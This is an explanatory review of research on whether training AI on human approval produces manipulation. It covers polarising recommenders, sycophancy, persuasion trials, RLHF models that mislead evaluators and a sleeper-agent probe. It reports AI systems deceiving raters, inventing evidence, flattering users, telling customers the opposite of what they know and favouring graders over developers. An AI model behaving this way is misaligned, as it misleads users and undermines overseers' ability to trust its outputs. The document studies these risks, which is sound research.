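A learner that counts only the present reward settles on honesty, which earns 1 point now, while the hook earns 0.8. If training also counts later rewards, the learner settles on the hook whenever a later point is worth more than 0.4 of a point now, including when both steps count equally.

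Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can't get someone addicted with a single recommendation, but a capable one trained over many steps could do so gradually. When contractors compare single answers, training has a short horizon, so it doesn't favour getting people addicted gradually. A short horizon doesn't prevent hidden failures, though, because training rewards those immediately.

Short horizons are also harder to guarantee than they look. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change their own future inputs. A system that predicts clicks, for example, can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better or by making them more predictable. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training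 would tend to learn it, and "pursued" if the learner actually does it. A short horizon leaves the incentive present but is supposed to keep it from being revealed.

Researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. The program's training counts only the current round, so it should learn to defect. If it cooperates instead, it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation. That would be harmless in this game, but a recommender that behaved the same way could give up immediate reward to change its users.

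Ordinary short-horizon learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners at once. It regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and adjusts their settings. With large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate. Each one was still learning from one round at a time, but the selection favoured those whose earlier cooperation had left them in a good position.

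Some programs cooperated even when selection took place after every round, so selection over a longer period wasn't the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. They found the same effect in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. With no selection between programs and no weight on future reward, Q-learning still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

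They also built a toy news service in which showing users an article made them more interested in its topic and affected how often they came back. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the audience faster. It caused this extra change only once accuracy passed about 60%, and below that level it caused less change than ordinary training. Because the simulation assumed that users drift, it can't show that real audiences do. It does show that changing the training procedure can bring out an incentive even when the reward stays the same.

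For chatbots, choosing which model to release is a weak form of selection that can play the same role. If a company trains on single answers but releases the version that test users return to most often, it adds a feedback loop with a longer horizon, and the effects may add up over many releases.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies the diagrams to systems with openly long horizons. A news recommender has data on clicks but not on the interests behind them. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their next clicks will probably differ, so the diagram needs a circle for interests that the system can't observe. Recommendations affect those interests, which in turn affect later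 clicks, and this creates a control incentive.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering with users "learnable" if the recommender can raise its reward by changing users' interests. They say a recommender "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it wouldn't have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. This second definition is close to the retraining test for the robot hand.

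They then trained a recommender with Q-learning on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session, the recommender suggested 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Based on some research on social media, the simulation made users more partisan when they saw articles from the opposing side.

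The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles, which the user, now more partisan, clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly left the centrist alone, whom it couldn't polarise. It also used the strategy on users who weren't included in its training.

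A much cruder recommender scored about as high. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their recommender kept learning to polarise people when a policy not aimed at polarising them would have done nearly as well. But the result also suggests that polarising people brought little benefit, even in a simulation designed to allow it. Real users have many more interests and react less predictably, which could make influencing them either more rewarding or much harder to learn.

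### Does a system act on the incentive?

Most of these results describe the behaviour that would earn the most reward, or what simple programs learn in simple worlds. Real training doesn't always find the highest-reward behaviour. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why a system may not respond to an incentive: it may have too little data, training or capacity, or training may settle on a good enough strategy before finding a better one.

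A well-known objection, associated with the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, is that reward isn't the trained system's goal. Training strengthens whatever produced the reward, and the resulting habits need not include pursuing reward. A chatbot that earned high ratings by being helpful may simply have become helpful. It would have no reason to look for ways to fool its raters, even if fooling them would raise its ratings.

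This is a good objection to assuming that a system plans to act on every control incentive it has. It is weaker against premise 3, which is only that training reinforces the behaviour, as it did with the robot hand. Baum and colleagues likewise say their argument assumes no goals beyond those that training rewards. A chatbot that habitually glossed over failures would mislead users whether or not it cared about its score.

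The objection does suggest that the danger is more limited, because a system with a misleading habit, unlike one that pursues high ratings, has no reason to look for a way round each fix. But some models may be moving towards pursuing high ratings. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training increasingly put its grader's judgement ahead of what developers or users wanted.

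The illustration can also put numbers on the earlier objection about clumsy first attempts. If raters catch 90% of an assistant's first attempts to hide a failure, hiding earns 0.09 on average and admitting earns 0.2, so training pushes the assistant towards honesty before it learns to hide failures well. Kasirzadeh and Evans guarded against this possibility by using a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy. The deep-learning version that industry uses might have settled on a good, safe policy and missed the tampering one. Their result therefore shows that tampering could earn more, but leaves open whether an industrial system would learn to do it.

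How much protection this gives depends on the kind of manipulation. With the illustration's numbers, an assistant needs to conceal successfully only about a quarter of the time, so it doesn't have to be very good at it. A language model's first attempts also won't be random, because it was trained on a great many excuses, sales pitches and half-truths written by people, and some of those attempts may be fairly good. Concealment can also develop by degrees, from a slightly vague account of an error to no mention of it. Strategies that reduce reward for a long time before they increase it are much harder to find by chance. A larger search still makes finding one more likely, and large populations most often led Krueger and colleagues' programs to give up present reward.

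People might seem to be a counterexample. They care a great deal about approval from childhood on, yet most don't manipulate everyone they meet. If approval can help make people decent, perhaps it can do the same for chatbots.

However, human approval seems to work differently from a rating. People can feel ashamed of a trick nobody has discovered and proud of a kindness nobody saw. They respond to what others would think of their motives, as well as to what others say about their actions. This is closer to Christiano's early proposal, in which a human's approval would apply to the steps of an AI's reasoning, than to a reward model that scores a finished answer. People also have friends and colleagues who know them for years and can compare what they have seen, while a rater may see only one answer.

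Still, the comparison with humans gives some grounds for hope. Language models can learn scruples as well as tricks from human writing, and a model that starts with some scruples may try fewer deceptions for training to reinforce. It is hard to judge from the human case how well those scruples would hold up under heavy training on ratings, because few people live under similar conditions. Perhaps the closest equivalent is a door-to-door salesman who works on commission and never expects to see the customer again, and such salesmen have a poor reputation for honesty.

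## How easily human judgement can be moved

Premise 2 is that a system can raise its judge's opinion of its work without improving the work. Researchers have tested this by measuring what people reward when they rate answers and how far a chatbot can deliberately shift people's opinions.

### What raters reward besides accuracy

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had online workers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly from language models. Other workers marked specific errors in the same texts, which let the researchers estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

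Some of this is haste, because facts take effort to check. But tone also misled the workers. Without telling them, the researchers instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Workers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more false statements than ordinary ones. The cautious answers actually contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and asserted less.

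Similarly, one flaw in an answer can make people judge its other qualities more harshly. The researchers included some answers to the wrong question, which the workers rightly marked as irrelevant. But the workers also reported more false statements in these answers, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

Across all the answers, assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good answers may just sound more confident, so this doesn't show that sounding confident earns a high score. Preliminary evidence suggests that RLHF makes the problem worse. A version of Meta's Llama 2 trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality scores. But the models differed in other ways too, and one from the company Cohere scored well with a fairly modest tone.

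People also rate longer replies more highly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss political issues with chatbots. When the researchers limited the chatbots to short replies at human typing speed, people rated their arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned correspondingly less. Some of the higher ratings for long replies may be deserved, since a long reply can contain more useful material. But people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and the share of a chatbot's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

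### Agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on about 11,600 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the examples came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases where the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

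They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed them about as readily as commercial chatbots do or disapproved. The table shows how the flattering replies changed people's views, compared with the critical ones.

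| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, but only 50% did after a flattering one. A warmer tone did not change these effects. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

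Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again, and some described it as "objective" or "honest". In the imagined quarrels, then, people gave higher ratings to advice that most outsiders would consider worse, which supports premise 2 fairly directly.

The live chats are weaker evidence, because nobody had established who was in the wrong, and in some cases the flattering chatbot may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, since participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. So some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than flattery making them surer. It's unclear whether people gave high ratings because the replies had convinced them or because agreement is pleasant. Training would reinforce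 the flattery in either case, though convincing people sounds more like manipulation than pleasing them does.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

None of those chatbots had been trained on data about what changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more persuasive such training could make a chatbot. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked with language models about political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

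The researchers tried two kinds of training for persuasion. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the other, they used about 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This reward model is much like the one in RLHF, except that it predicts belief change instead of approval. This method was a mild form of optimisation because it only selected among finished drafts and left the chatbot unchanged.

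Imitation added about a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The reward model added 2.3 points for freely downloadable models. It raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. For commercial models it added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

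The models usually became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Choosing replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the downloadable models. Imitation, which hadn't made the models more persuasive, raised the share by 4.9 points. The largest losses came from prompting. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

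That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to be accurate. The two versions apparently differed only in the later stages of training, so OpenAI's ordinary product training may have made the model more persuasive and less accurate. But the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and the changes may have had nothing to do with users' approval.

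Models persuaded people better when they made more claims that someone could check, but models that made more of these claims also got more of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. By the test for intent, the false claims therefore look more like a side effect than a tactic. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who believe a false claim are misled even if something else changed their minds.

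Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, they estimated a shift of about 16 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The 2026 trials compared chatbots with people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 text conversations and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Chatbots moved opinion further than every group of people:

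| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues, had been paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to about 4 points.

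When the chatbots were held to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. Debaters typically wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the chatbots without these limits sent 294 words almost at once. The limits reduced the chatbots' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Their advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can say, with little sign of any special insight into people's minds.

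Chatbots also persuaded people to give more money to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in these trials had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose, and most people don't ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income,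 a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation.

On a yes-or-no measure of support, the covert campaign moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A broader set of questions showed a small, barely detectable shift. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

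The main obstacle to persuasion was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Brief mentions also had little effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but changed their minds no more. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

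This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily shift public opinion by adding a secret instruction. It's weaker evidence about training on approval, because a rater has to read the answer and so can't avoid exposure. In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. With every participant assigned the topic, one task moved attitudes about five times as far as the eight-week campaign had, and over half the effect remained three weeks later.

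In another test, they took messages that had originally received covertly persuasive replies, generated openly persuasive alternatives, and scored both with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The covert replies scored clearly higher. This suggests that training on approval may discourage open persuasion much more than covert persuasion. The test compared only these two styles, so it doesn't show that a covertly persuasive reply would score higher than an honest one.

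### How much of this is manipulation?

Persuasive effects fade. In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the 2026 trials five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also vanished after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for elections but much less for training, because a rater's mistaken belief only has to last until they give the rating.

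A better objection is that much of this persuasion looks legitimate. In the 2025 trials, fact-checking software rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and offering facts and evidence was the most successful strategy. Someone who changes their mind after hearing 20 relevant facts may simply have learned something. If so, the trials show that people respond to reasons, as good judges should.

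People responded about equally to accurate and inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that matters to a particular person. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only this last explanation clearly involves a weakness in judgement, and the experiments can't distinguish between the explanations. But even a sensible person who takes each claim at face value is easy to mislead when claims arrive faster than anyone could check them.

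The political trials also tested a different kind of opinion from a rater's. A rater's opinion of an answer is a few seconds old, so it is probably easier to move than a view on immigration or taxes, which may be years old and tied to a person's loyalties. However, a rater can compare the answer with the question, look things up or run the code, and a company can pay for experts. The trials show that a chatbot can shift beliefs quickly, but they did not measure how often such a shift would get a bad answer past a careful rater.

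The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, is similarly cautious, describing the understanding of AI manipulation as limited. It leaves open whether AI can instil false beliefs as easily as true ones. It also calls for more tests in realistic conditions, which are hard to run ethically. Velez and colleagues have since run one. According to the report, the risk could rise sharply through training and users' growing dependence, or level off because of practical obstacles. The report finds little evidence that people can protect themselves. Labelling text as AI-generated hasn't reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive.

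### Learning people's weaknesses

A system that learns from people's reactions will learn something about both what they value and where their judgement fails. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that learning about people's irrationality is more dangerous than learning about their values. A system that has learned only about their irrational habits has to exploit them to achieve its goal, whereas one that has learned only what they value has to offer them something worthwhile.

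Behaviour alone doesn't reveal which is which. Someone who watches a series until two in the morning may love it, or may dislike it and be unable to resist the cliffhangers. Write $R$ for a person's values, $p$ for the way they turn values into choices, including their irrational habits, and $\pi$ for their resulting behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong use an earlier result that

$$H(R, p) > H(\pi)$$

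where $H$ measures information. A full account of someone's values and habits contains more information than their behaviour does, so several different accounts can fit the same behaviour. A system therefore needs extra assumptions about people to tell a value from a weakness, and if it gets them wrong it may treat the weakness as something to satisfy.

They illustrate the danger with a simulated video app that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a reward if the user watches it to the end. Every video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Let $\Delta_R$ be the mismatch between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the mismatch between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user finishes the video is

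$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

but its value to the user is

$$10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$$

The tricks affect whether people keep watching but add nothing to the value of doing so. A score below zero means the user would have been better off doing something else. The outcomes for two apps that both know the user fully show how far these goals can diverge:

| What the app selects for | Videos finished | Average value to the user |
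|---|---|---|
| The video the user is most likely to finish | 77% | −2.4 |
| The video that best fits the user's preferences | 46% | +3 |

Much of this result follows from the simulation's assumptions. The researchers made tricks exactly as effective as quality and chose the point at which watching becomes a waste of time. If tricks had little effect on whether people finished a video, the two apps would choose similar videos and the harm would shrink. Experiments are needed to measure how effective real tricks are. In one by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised quality ratings moderately.

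Gorman and Armstrong also simulated apps that started with only part of this information. Users finished as many videos on an app given only their preferences as on one given only their weaknesses, and the first app harmed them less. But that app kept learning from what users watched, and its choices became worse for them as it learned their weaknesses. Withholding information about people's weaknesses would therefore protect them only temporarily if the system were still rewarded for finished videos.

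## What training on evaluators' approval has produced

If raters favour confident and agreeable answers, training on their ratings should produce more of them. Researchers have looked for this effect in language models since at least 2022 and have found it, but less consistently than expected. Critics have also found serious flaws in the best-known experiment.

### What the preference data rewarded

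*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged it.

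To test whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers used 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

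When a user is wrong, an assistant can't both agree and tell the truth. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, generated thousands of answers endorsing each one, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these false answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters usually preferred the explained correction too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the false answer, they probably did so because that answer was well written.

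Agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices to check whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers using a public website) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
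| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the simple view that people teach models to flatter them. But the datasets differed widely. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

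A model could learn to agree with everyone even if evaluators reward agreement only when the user is right. If most users in the data are right, agreeing every time can still earn high ratings.

### How much sycophancy training adds

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on such a reward makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the original model. With that penalty, ideal training would multiply the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

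Suppose a user believes something false and the model either agrees or corrects them. Let $p$ be the original model's chance of agreeing, $m_1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over corrections, and $Z$ the average over all answers. The chance of agreeing then changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

As a hypothetical example, if every agreeing answer earned one point more than every correction, with $\beta = 1$, a model that originally agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing about 40% of the time, while one that originally agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. This training amplifies a tendency the model already has, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

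Harder training can also reverse the change in sycophancy. As $\beta$ grows, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate $m_1$, so sycophancy may rise even if corrections score better on average. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards for agreement and correction often differed, and these differences changed the models' behaviour in every set-up.

Tests on real systems have given more mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts, two kinds of sycophancy fell, though by less than when they used a version of the reward model prompted to value truth. Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' preferences and repeated their mistakes during reinforcement learning, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began.

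In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates example answers, and then trains on people's preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, the models scored at least 92% as high after the imitation stage as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after the imitation stage came in one model's final stage, which used automatically verifiable rewards, so human preferences can't easily explain it.

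This is good evidence that much sycophancy has other causes, but it doesn't rule out approval as a cause. These models learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, which may have pushed them towards winning approval less strongly than full RLHF would. Some of the example answers may also have come from older chatbots trained on approval.

When a model replaces the human judge, its instructions also affect what the trained model learns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that made an AI judge favour agreement. Training a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with rubrics that played them down. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

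### Wrong answers that look right

A sycophantic model mostly repeats what the user already thinks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training also makes a model better at convincing people that its mistakes are correct. They used what they described as standard RLHF and didn't tell the models to mislead anyone.

In the first task, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They then hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide whether the model was right. The readers had three minutes to decide and could consult the story.

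In the second task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. In a pilot study, human evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's. Ten students with programming experience then judged the finished programs, with ten minutes for each.

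The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether they were judging the version of the model from before or after RLHF. The model's accuracy barely changed during training, but the evaluators' approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
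| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote more tests for them. Most individual evaluators also got worse. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

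The evaluators' comments show how the trained models misled them. The story model made up evidence even before RLHF, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one answer and picked out passages that seemed to support it, and its faulty reasoning was harder to spot. In one case it invented statistics about academic publishing, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

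After RLHF, the coding model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Its faulty programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one example, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, yet it was the later one that fooled the evaluator.

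### Why the lie detector failed

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity. Other researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the probe had scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method and tried many settings, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

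A likely reason is that the sleeper agent switched between sabotage and ordinary work, which left a clear internal trace. The RLHF model had no such switch because it wrote every program in the style that had been rewarded, and it may have had no internal sign that a particular program was wrong.

The probe may instead have missed a signal that exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets the result as a failure to transfer from one kind of deception to another, which leaves open whether a different probe would work. Either way, a detector that catches planted deception may miss deception that training produces by accident.

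### A failed replication

The most serious criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, their post for the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that their copy of the story model gave the same letter, A or B, almost every time. They checked the original code and found two problems. The reward models were never given the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model being trained was given only the opening of each story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

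They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer version of Llama and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended partly on the choice of model.

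Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that the original model fooled its evaluators still stands. But that experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. It better supports the narrower claim that if a system can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, training will improve whatever else earns reward, in this case persuasiveness. When the newer model had a realistic chance to earn reward by being right, it did.

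Wen's team replied that they had limited the information intentionally, because real judges often can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable defence of using a weak judge, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model. The main worry about optimising for approval is that a system will know more than its judge, and this model often knew less than the human evaluators.

The programming result is more convincing, because the model saw most problem descriptions in full and rewarding a program for passing two easy tests is a plausible stand-in for a hurried reviewer. However, the training code cut off about 30% of the descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense style that students found hard to read. The result also comes from only ten students and one small model.

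### Claims that ignore what the model knows

A model that can't know the answer may just be guessing persuasively, so *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controlled what the model knew. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

In their simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone. The customer can see only the prices. The assistant has product information showing that the cheapest item has the feature or lacks it, or else the information leaves the question open. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. For one of them, they report how often it claimed that the item had the feature:

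| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To check whether the model had become confused about the facts, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

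$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The model's beliefs stayed largely intact, but they had less influence on what it told customers.

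The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose to over 80%. Misleading but literally true statements became much more common and roughly twice as harmful to customers' choices. This finding is less certain than the one about false claims about features, because human labellers agreed very little about which statements were misleading in this way. The increases were much smaller outside the shop, mostly between 4 and 10% on a broader set of advice tasks and on political questions.

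The experiment exaggerates the incentive that most developers create, because it rewarded the assistant only for customers' satisfaction before they had used the product. One proposed remedy is to ask for ratings later. Still, the assistant often had the correct information and told the customer the opposite, so the experiment is stronger evidence of deception than the story task.

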